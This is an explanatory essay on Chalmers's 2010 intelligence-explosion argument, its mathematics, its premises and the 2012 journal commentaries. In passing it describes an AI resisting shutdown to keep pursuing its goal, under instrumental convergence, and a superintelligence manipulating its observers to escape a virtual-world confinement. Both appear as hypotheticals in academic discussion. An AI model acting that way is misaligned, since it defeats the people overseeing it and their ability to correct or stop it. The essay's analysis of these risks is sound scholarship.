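# Chalmers's 2010 singularity argument, its critics, and whether academic critiques of AI risk aim at the right argument

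## What is an intelligence explosion, and how does it differ from an AI catastrophe?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, rapidly leading to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned it into an argument with numbered premises, which academics have been criticising ever since. Some critics, especially the philosopher David Thorstad, think the evidence for an explosion is thin and that this weakens the case for fearing human extinction from AI. But an explosion and a catastrophe are different events, so doubt about the first doesn't obviously reduce the danger of the second.

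### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

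Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why a machine that is better than people at design could build something better than itself. People designed the first such machine, so if it can design something better than anything people can design, it can design something better than itself. Its successor is in turn better at design than the machine that made it, so the same reasoning applies again, and the sequence continues as long as each machine does what it is capable of doing.

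Good expected ultraintelligent machines to follow soon after human-level ones. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody would bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

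### The speed explosion

A separate line of thought concerns how fast machines think, whatever their intelligence. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest*, a post to a futurist mailing list by a writer who later became one of the best-known voices on AI risk, put it in a few lines. Computer power doubles every two years. Suppose that AI researchers, themselves running on computers, take over the work of improving computers. Each doubling then takes two years of the researchers' own time. The first one takes two calendar years. After it the researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, and the one after that six months:

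2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

The total time after each doubling is 2, 3, 3.5, then 3.75 years. Each doubling takes half of the time left before the four-year mark, so infinitely many doublings fit inside four years.

Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that greater intelligence isn't needed to overcome this difficulty if computers keep speeding up their own improvement. But his reply assumes that two years of research will always double hardware speed again, however advanced the hardware already is. Hanson's objection applies here too, because chips might also become harder to improve.

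The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had worked out a fuller version a decade earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. With t for time in years and R for the rate of spending on artificial researchers, the model has two equations:

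dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

The community grows as fast as money can buy new members, and computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double the power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, a large community that doubles in size grows about four times as fast, and c reaches infinity at a finite date. In Solomonoff's example, ten thousand machines of human capacity cost $100 million, somebody spends $10 million a year on them, and c reaches infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff did not believe this would happen, and warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations have broken down. He predicted only that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those years.

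Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent. Machines could keep getting faster without getting any cleverer, or keep getting cleverer while running at the same speed. But the two work best together. In his example, every two subjective years a machine produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Multiplying intelligence by a hundred takes 49 generations, which would be 98 years if each generation took two calendar years. Because speed doubles each generation, all 49 fit within four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule out endless growth, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

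### What "singularity" means

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" to this discussion in 1983, and Chalmers distinguishes three senses in which people have used it. In the loose sense, it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is the point at which speed and intelligence become infinite, as in the four-year example. Chalmers uses the moderate sense throughout his article, meaning an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines. This requires neither a speed explosion nor infinite growth. Proof that nothing in nature grows to infinity would therefore refute the strict singularity but not Chalmers's claim.

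### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the later dispute is about growth rates, so it helps to compare three kinds of growth. Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Years elapsed | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 every two years | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 4 |
| Exponential: doubles every two years | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 | 8 |
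| Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | none |

The hyperbolic row is Yudkowsky's series again. It follows the formula 4/(4 − t), where t is years elapsed, and is undefined at t = 4. All three quantities have the same value at the start and are equal again after two years.

Whether exponential growth counts as "accelerating" depends on how one measures growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes relative growth, which is the percentage change, from absolute growth, which is the amount added. Going from 1 to 2 is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, and the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. The exponential quantity in the table adds 1 in its first two years, 2 in the next two and 4 in the two after that, so it accelerates in absolute terms, but its relative growth rate stays at 100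 percent every two years. Hyperbolic growth accelerates on both measures.

Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. That is why most writers who model an explosion assume hyperbolic growth. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

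Growth of this kind does occur in the real world for a while, but it usually stops. Thorstad's example is world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. A famous 1960 model extended the curve to an infinite population by 2026. A 2019 United Nations projection has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. A hyperbolic curve that fits past data is poor evidence that the quantity will become infinite, as Solomonoff also argued.

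### What would count as a catastrophe

None of the material so far concerns harm. The vocabulary for harm comes mostly from Bostrom, who founded a research institute at Oxford on threats to humanity's future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) calls a risk existential if it could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently ruin that life's chances of a good future. An existential catastrophe happens when such a risk is realized, and it need not kill everyone. For example, in the class Bostrom calls "flawed realization", humanity attains the most advanced technology possible, but in a way that is dismal and irreparable.

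*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states two further ideas that explain why a very capable machine might cause such a catastrophe even if nobody built it to be malicious.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a system could have that skill without caring about people. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it is not a prediction about which goals real systems will have.

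Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. The standard example is self-preservation. An AI that doesn't value its own survival still has a reason to avoid being switched off if its goal is to count grains of sand, because it can't count them once it is off. Bostrom credits two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro as the pioneering work on this idea, and adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice such reasons.

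Neither thesis depends on how fast AI improves. Both would apply to a machine that human engineers had improved slowly over fifty years, provided it had goals and was good enough at planning.

### Two conclusions

An argument that superintelligence will exist is about what machines will be able to do. It doesn't show that AI will cause an existential catastrophe for humanity without further premises about what the machines will aim at and whether people will be able to correct or stop them. Chalmers's numbered argument ends at superintelligence, and he says he will not try to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad.

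Good kept the two questions apart from the start. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), an IBM research lecture, he said it was clear that an "explosion" would follow once a good enough machine began designing a better one. He left open whether the result would be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. That would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 article also separates the two questions. Its most quoted sentence, about the last invention, includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Chalmers's quotation ends just before that condition.

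Good was confident that an intelligence explosion would happen, but he did not know whether the value of an ultraintelligent machine would be positive or negative. He took another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain." Yet he opened the same article by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

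Fears of an AI catastrophe also don't depend on the idea of an explosion, since people worried about machines taking over long before anyone had described one. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser published under his username, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were building their own successors. In Butler's account, people improve the machines year by year until they find themselves the inferior race. The timeline also quotes a writer named Cade, who described a political dilemma in 1966. If a government restricts what its thinking machine may know, it gets worse advice, and a rival that lifts its own restrictions first may come to dominate the world. But a government that lifts them has in effect surrendered the country to the machine's judgment. Cade's machines get their superhuman thinking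 ability from a major national effort, and the passage doesn't mention machines designing better ones.

Predicting an intelligence explosion, predicting superintelligence and predicting an AI catastrophe are therefore three separate claims. An explosion is one route to superintelligence, but decades of ordinary engineering might be another, so a person can reject the explosion and still expect superintelligence. A person can also expect superintelligence and think it will go well. Someone who expects neither an explosion nor superintelligence may still fear what less capable systems could do in enough important positions.

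An intelligence explosion still bears on the danger, because people would have far less time to notice a mistake if the rise took days than if it took decades. Arguments for catastrophe that use a sudden rise as a premise lose that support if the premise fails, but other arguments are unaffected. How much refuting the explosion should lower our estimate of the risk therefore depends on which arguments people actually made for catastrophe. Academic critics have been producing refutations since the commentaries on Chalmers's article, and it matters whether they were refuting the claim that superintelligence will exist or the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

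## What does Chalmers's argument claim, and does it conclude anything about danger?

Chalmers put his argument into numbered premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false, and can then see what it costs to deny it. He uses three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes as follows:

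1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers calls the first premise the equivalence premise, because it is about machines that match us. He calls the second the extension premise and the third the amplification premise.

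"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s. Chalmers made these limits loose on purpose. Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. Showing that AI was fifty years away would not have contradicted his first premise. Similarly, the third premise would still be true if AI+ took thirty years to become AI++.

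A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be one, and so could a decision to ban the research. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion close to a tautology. If machines lacked the ability to design much better machines, for example, the third premise would be false, but this would not count as a defeater.

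### Why expect AI, and then AI+?

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with the emulation argument. He argues that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. He expects that before long people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He counts anything that reproduces those patterns as AI.

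Philosophers had attacked every step of this long before 2010. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, which concerns the limits of formal mathematical systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thinking, and John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a successful emulation might have no mind. Chalmers thinks all of these objections fail, but he mostly frames his argument to avoid them. It doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. Penrose, for example, believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he accepts that they are mechanical, so engineers might build a device that uses them too. Chalmers avoids Searle and Block's objection by stipulating that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour, since systems that produce superintelligent outputs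 would transform the world whether or not they understand anything.

That leaves the view that a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways nobody could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism. He sees little evidence for a version this strong, but he does not consider the matter settled.

Chalmers's second argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. One could object that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex to duplicate, and Chalmers claims only a prima facie case. He also admits that every method of building AI had proved harder than its pioneers predicted, and that this record should make us more cautious.

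To support the extension premise, Chalmers defines an extendible method as one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, improving it will produce AI+, so the premise depends on whether AI will come from such a method. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. This is awkward for Chalmers, since emulation is his main reason for expecting AI. He replies that emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large clusters, and could help researchers find an extendible method. Machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming all look extendible to him, since people can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

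The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects to this step. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes his complaint that believers in a singularity confuse being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. His example is Chalmers's sentence about machine learning, but that sentence is about people improving the learning algorithm. The extension premise doesn't require a machine to improve itself or build anything. Walsh's distinction matters more for the amplification premise, where the machines take over the designing.

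### The induction from AI+ to AI++

Good's reasoning shows at most that each machine can build a better one. It doesn't show that the sequence reaches superintelligence, because the improvements might get smaller and smaller. Chalmers deals with this by setting a minimum size for each improvement.

Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, which may be a human being. The Greek letter δ (delta) stands for the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. After that, AIₙ₊₁ is by definition a system that AIₙ created and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument has three steps:

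1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above zero, if AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 depends on the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have created. AI₁ meets this condition because it is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ. Since AI₀ created AI₁, it follows that AI₁ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, and absent defeaters it will. That system, AI₂, is also at least δ more intelligent than its creator, so the same reasoning applies to it, and so on without end.

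The claim about capacity depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems." He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and says that denying it is perhaps an opponent's most promising move. The rest of the induction is definitions and logic, except for step 3, which raises the question of how to measure δ.

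If δ is a fixed amount, progress is slow. Suppose that AI₁ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, that every later generation adds the same amount again, and that AI++ means a hundred times the creator's intelligence. It takes 990 generations to get there. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio instead, so that each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before. The number of generations n then satisfies

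1.1ⁿ = 100, so n = ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3

so it takes the same 49 generations as in his example of the two explosions combined.

His own example of how proportionality might fail is that a 10 percent increase leads to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. After infinitely many generations the total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ... ≈ 1.214

Every generation is more intelligent than its creator, as Good said it would be, but none is more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

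| Generation | Each gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.214 |

Returns can also diminish without imposing a ceiling. If successive generations gain 10 percent, 10/2 percent, 10/3 percent and so on, intelligence eventually passes every finite level. But a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, or roughly two trillion years at one generation per second, so superintelligence would be possible in principle but too far off to matter in practice.

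Chalmers accepts that the thesis may not hold for all possible systems or all the way to infinity, but he shows that it only needs to hold within one class of systems whose members can build further members of the class, for one value of δ, and for a limited number of generations. A hundred generations would do, for example, if a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence.

The induction also contains no dates. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one trip around the loop takes the "generation time", and treats it as a neglected part of the subject. With 10 percent gains, 49 generations take about four years if each lasts a month, and 49 years if each lasts a year, which still counts as "within decades". If each lasts ten years, the process takes almost five centuries, and the third premise is false even though the proportionality thesis is true.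 To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds a separate assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. That would speed up the thinking, but it might not speed up everything else as much. Ord notes that some loops that could improve AI, such as designing a better training process, take months, while others, such as developing the next technology for printing chips, take decades.

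It is also unclear what it means for a machine to be 10 percent more intelligent. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Ord illustrates the difficulty with Elo ratings, which rank chess players. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds of winning, so progress in computer chess is roughly linear in Elo but exponential on the basic measure. Chalmers responds by admitting only scales that fit our intuitive judgments well enough for "a hundred times human intelligence" to deserve the name superintelligence. This keeps the conclusion interesting, but there is no agreed scale of that kind, so it is hard to test whether gains in design ability are proportionate to gains in intelligence.

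### How Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis

Chalmers defends this assumption only briefly, although his argument depends heavily on it. He expects that 10 percent increases in intelligence-related abilities would lead to all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs, so that the next generation's gain would be well over 10 percent. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average human. He considers the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designed nothing of importance.

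The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's article notes how brief this support is, and Thorstad does not find it persuasive. The example does show that a modest advantage can greatly affect what somebody designs. But it concerns a single step, at the human level, and the thesis has to hold for about fifty steps in a row.

Chalmers argues that even if returns do diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still have at least some of the effects of an explosion. For example, if the machine from the table that levels off at 21 percent above its starting point ran a thousand times faster than a person, it could do a thousand years of thinking in a year. This is a reasonable point about consequences, but it doesn't rescue the third premise. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence,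 so by his definitions this fast machine would not be AI++. Refuting the proportionality thesis would therefore refute the formal argument, but the machine may still be a reason to worry.

### The version without "intelligence"

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that it can be compared between a person and a machine. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two cognitive capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is some other capacity we care about that increases when G increases enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. Ord notes that AI already helps write the code for new AI systems.

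Write G(x) for the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) for the highest amount of G in any system that x could create. Then G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. First, we can create something with more G than we have. Second, for any two systems a and b in the line of descent, if a has more G than b, then

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

This is the proportionality thesis again, written as an inequality. Let AI₀ be us, and let δ be the ratio of G(AI₁) to G(AI₀). It follows that

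G′(AI₁) ≥ δ · G′(AI₀) ≥ δ · G(AI₁)

The first inequality is the proportionality condition, and the second holds because we were able to create AI₁. So AI₁ can create a system with at least δ times its own G. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times ours.

The link from G to H is much weaker. Chalmers requires only "loose tracking", meaning that for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system in the line exceeds that level of H. In one of his examples, a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows 10 percent per generation, that takes 73 generations instead of 49. Loose tracking also allows far slower growth. If H were the base-10 logarithm of G, raising H from 1 to 100 would take about 2,400 generations. The G and H version therefore implies that H will explode eventually, but not when.

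In Chalmers's argument, "superintelligence" may cover some abilities and leave out others. Chalmers says we care about a singularity because we care about particular capacities, such as doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy. Most of these do not amplify themselves, so they will grow explosively only if they increase along with a capacity that does. He thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness. Even when a capacity does not increase along with a self-amplifying one, the ability to create systems that have it may. Machines that get better at design, for example, might get better at making happy machines without becoming happier themselves.

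### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sorts the ways in which a singularity could fail to happen into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles are reasons why no interesting capacity amplifies itself. One is that we might be close to the upper limit of possible intelligence, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. Another is that higher levels might exist but humans cannot create anything above their own, which his arguments for AI and AI+ are meant to show is unlikely. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A related worry is that designers who improve a system in small steps may get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers replies that designers can also identify a promising system of a quite different kind and build it directly.

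A correlation obstacle would exist if some capacity exploded but few of the other capacities we care about grew with it. For example, machines might become extremely good at programming but remain mediocre at science, war and diplomacy. Chalmers leaves open how closely these abilities are correlated, but suspects that enough of them are to make any explosion interesting.

Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, can be situational or motivational. Situational defeaters include wars, accidents and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are choices not to proceed. People may decide not to build AI+, governments may try to stop them, or the AI+ may not want successors, perhaps because its designers made it that way or because it sees that having them is against its interests. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent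 AI, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. He still considers motivational defeaters the most likely to stop a singularity.

Since the conclusion includes the words "absent defeaters", a manifestation obstacle can't refute it. A thousand-year ban on AI research, for example, would prevent superintelligence without refuting Chalmers's conclusion. A critic needs a structural obstacle to show that the argument is unsound. The distinction between the two kinds of obstacle is less clear for resources. Chalmers treats a shortage of resources as a defeater, but he admits in a footnote that one could also say that a system without the necessary resources never had the capacity. If each generation of AI cost ten times as much as the last, one could call that a defeater, which would leave the argument intact, or a failure of proportionality,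 which would make it unsound.

### Would a superintelligence have good values?

None of the premises is about what an AI++ would want or do. Chalmers discusses danger elsewhere in the article. His introduction mentions an end to the human race and an arms race of warring machines, alongside a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty. In later sections, which he presents as separate from the argument for a singularity, he discusses how to "negotiate" one, meaning how to improve the chances of a good outcome.

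Whether AI++ would be benign depends largely on an old disagreement in philosophy. David Hume held that values are independent of rationality, a view close to the orthogonality thesis, while Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a morality explosion, and AI++ would presumably be benign. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, cites this part of Chalmers's article for the point that any argument from superintelligence to risk must assume that superintelligence does not imply benevolence.

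Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain. He gives several reasons why a very intelligent system might not be moral even if there is something to Kant's view. The system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant's idea of rationality may already include morality, in which case a system could be very intelligent without being rational in his sense. And even if intelligence does influence values, it may not make them more moral. The Kantian view also raises a problem for building safe machines, because a sufficiently intelligent system might reject the values its designers gave it as irrational.

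If Hume was right, the values of these machines depend on how people build them. Chalmers would prefer the first AI+ to be an enhanced or emulated human, since it would probably keep human values, whose faults we at least understand. For other kinds of AI, he considers making the machine value whatever fulfils human values, but it might then fulfil those values by changing them. Designers could instead make it value particular things that people value, such as peace or scientific progress, but people might then compete with it for those things. Designers might be able to program values in directly, but if a machine learns or evolves, they can only influence its values, for instance by rewarding some actions and not others. Evolution worries him most, because a system selected for its own reproduction is not especially likely to defer to another species.

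Even if the first machine has good values, later ones may not. An AI+ in a crisis might have to create a powerful successor immediately, without time to get the successor's values right. Chalmers expects disaster by our standards if a powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong values ever exists, even if those values aren't hostile. He writes that if a system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run.

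He also considers keeping the machines in a virtual world until people have checked that they are safe. He thinks this is hopeless for AI++. People must observe such a system to learn anything from it, and a system that understood human psychology would know what to show or tell them to be let out. He writes that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." He thinks the prospects are better for early AI and AI+, especially if the systems know little about us. He also suggests making the first machines strongly averse to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before permitting the next. He warns that commercial and military competition may lead people to ignore all of these precautions.

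### Even a small chance

Chalmers does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. His practical conclusion is that if there is even a small chance of a singularity, we should think hard about what form it will take and whether we can influence it. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he wrote that a 1 percent chance of a singularity within the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that the stakes justify discussing the risk even if one considers a singularity very improbable.

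Chalmers's conclusion is hard to refute because it is modest. Even if a critic persuaded everyone that the probability of a singularity was 5 percent instead of 50 percent, it would still hold. But it only supports studying the problem. Showing that AI is among the greatest dangers humanity faces, or that governments should restrict it, would require some idea of how likely the bad outcome is, and his article does not provide one.

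### What a catastrophe argument would have to add

Starting from the claim that there will be AI++, one needs at least five further premises to conclude that there will be an existential catastrophe:

1. The AI++ will have goals and act on them.
2. Its goals will give little or no weight to human survival and welfare.
3. Its abilities will include those needed to overpower or outmanoeuvre people.
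4. People will fail to confine it, correct it or switch it off.
5. The result will be extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, rather than a lesser harm.

Chalmers says something relevant to each of these but defends none of them as a premise. He adopts the first as a working assumption and admits that it may be a sort of anthropomorphism. Hume's view makes the second possible, but a system that could have any values could also have good ones, so one must also show that designers are likely to fail to give it good ones. The third depends on whether the capacity to take over the world increases along with G. His pessimism about virtual worlds supports the fourth in the case of AI++. As for the fifth, extinction is only one of four possible outcomes he describes for people in a world with AI+ or AI++. The others are isolation, inferiority, and integration, in which people become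 superintelligent themselves.

Later arguments did include premises of this kind. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's work on superintelligence, breaks his case into propositions. One is that a system with a large enough lead in intelligence will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to determine the fate of the world. Another is that any intelligent system will come to pursue greater intelligence as a means to its other goals. Chalmers uses neither premise. Bostrom expects machines to have a motive for improving themselves, but Chalmers allows that an AI+ might not want a successor and counts that as a possible defeater.

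An AI catastrophe also doesn't require all of Chalmers's premises to be true. His warning about wrong values covers a powerful AI+ as well as AI++, so it would still apply if the proportionality thesis were false and machines never became much more intelligent than the most intelligent human. In discussing defeaters, he also says he cannot rule out that artificial systems will cause a disaster that ends technological progress before AI+ arrives. AI would then have caused a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, and his conclusion would still be true because the disaster would count as a defeater.

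## What did the 26 commentators attack, and what did they leave alone?

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's article in 2010 and filled two special issues with commentaries on it in 2012. In *Introduction* (2012), guest editor Uziel Awret recalls discussing the singularity talk with Chalmers during a consciousness conference in Tucson, where they agreed that it would suit the journal. They wanted responses from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, biologists and others.

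In his reply, Chalmers counts nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the authors. The others include an economist, a neuroscientist, a physicist, a psychiatrist and two writers. He leaves out one of the 26 pieces, which is about consciousness, and sorts the rest by their view of the claim that a singularity is likely. About four wholeheartedly endorse it, about eleven lean that way or at least discuss it sympathetically, three are mildly sceptical and about seven are wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of the wholehearted sceptics engage in detail with his arguments for the premises: the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky.

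Chalmers also sorts the pieces by their main subject:

| Main subject | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Whether there will be AI or a singularity | 12 |
| How to manage a singularity | 3 |
| What a singularity would be like | 3 |
| Consciousness | 3 |
| Personal identity | 3 |
| Links to science fiction and theology | 2 |

So fewer than half of the commentaries are mainly about whether his conclusion is true.

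### Can a machine match a person?

Most of the sceptics attacked the first premise, that there will be human-level AI. According to Awret's summary, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is computational, and thought that replacing neurons one by one with artificial parts is logically conceivable but meaningless in practice. Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, argued that a brain does more than process symbols and that nobody can separate it from its surroundings. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture and the way information depends on its context.

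Chalmers gives all three the same answer. His argument doesn't equate intelligence with information processing, so a critic can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" and make the same argument. If brains produce understanding, an emulated brain should too. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give the machine a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain.

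This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines can never have these things, but it is weaker on timing. Heylighen had suggested that a lack of values could act like a shortage of resources and make an explosion level off. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, and that an AI could have one. But a machine that has to learn from physical objects and people learns at their pace, however fast its hardware is, and Chalmers relies on fast hardware to get from AI+ to AI++ within decades. A simulated world would remove the delay but would need much more computing.

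Plotnitsky objected that nobody can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and that the brain, or the history that produced it, may be too complex to reproduce in the time Chalmers allows. Chalmers points out that his phrase "before long" allows for centuries. He expects people to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, then adds a century for the remaining structure of the brain and another for the body and its environment. He admits that "these seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science."

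The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that existing AI was a long way from the human level, and that designing something more intelligent than a person requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers again answered the first point by saying that his argument allows centuries for AI to reach that level. To the second, he replied that a brute-force copy of a brain would need little theory, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce intelligence in a way quite unlike how ours arose. Later developments support his reply about machine learning, since the AI systems of the following decade drew little on any finished theory of the human mind.

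### Did evolution just get lucky?

Two authors on Chalmers's side, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, raised the most serious problem with his evolutionary argument. Shulman was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that organised much of the early discussion of the subject. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) begins from the fact that every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced it. Suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The people on that one planet would still find that evolution had produced them. We therefore can't tell from the bare fact that we evolved whether intelligence is easy to evolve.

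What our own evolution tells us about how easily intelligence evolves depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the "self-indication assumption", your existence favours theories on which there are more observers. There would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this assumption strongly supports Chalmers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to settling the matter with almost no biological evidence. Under the rival "self-sampling assumption", you reason as if you had been picked at random from all observers of your kind, and the details of evolutionary history start to matter.

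It helps to know whether an ability evolved more than once, because our existence guarantees only that every step we needed happened once, in our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also have memory and use tools. So do crows. One crow, named Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This counts against the idea that everything between the first nervous systems and a clever animal was a fluke. But the algorithms in an octopus's brain may not scale up to human intelligence, and the worm may already have had some lucky feature that all its descendants needed.

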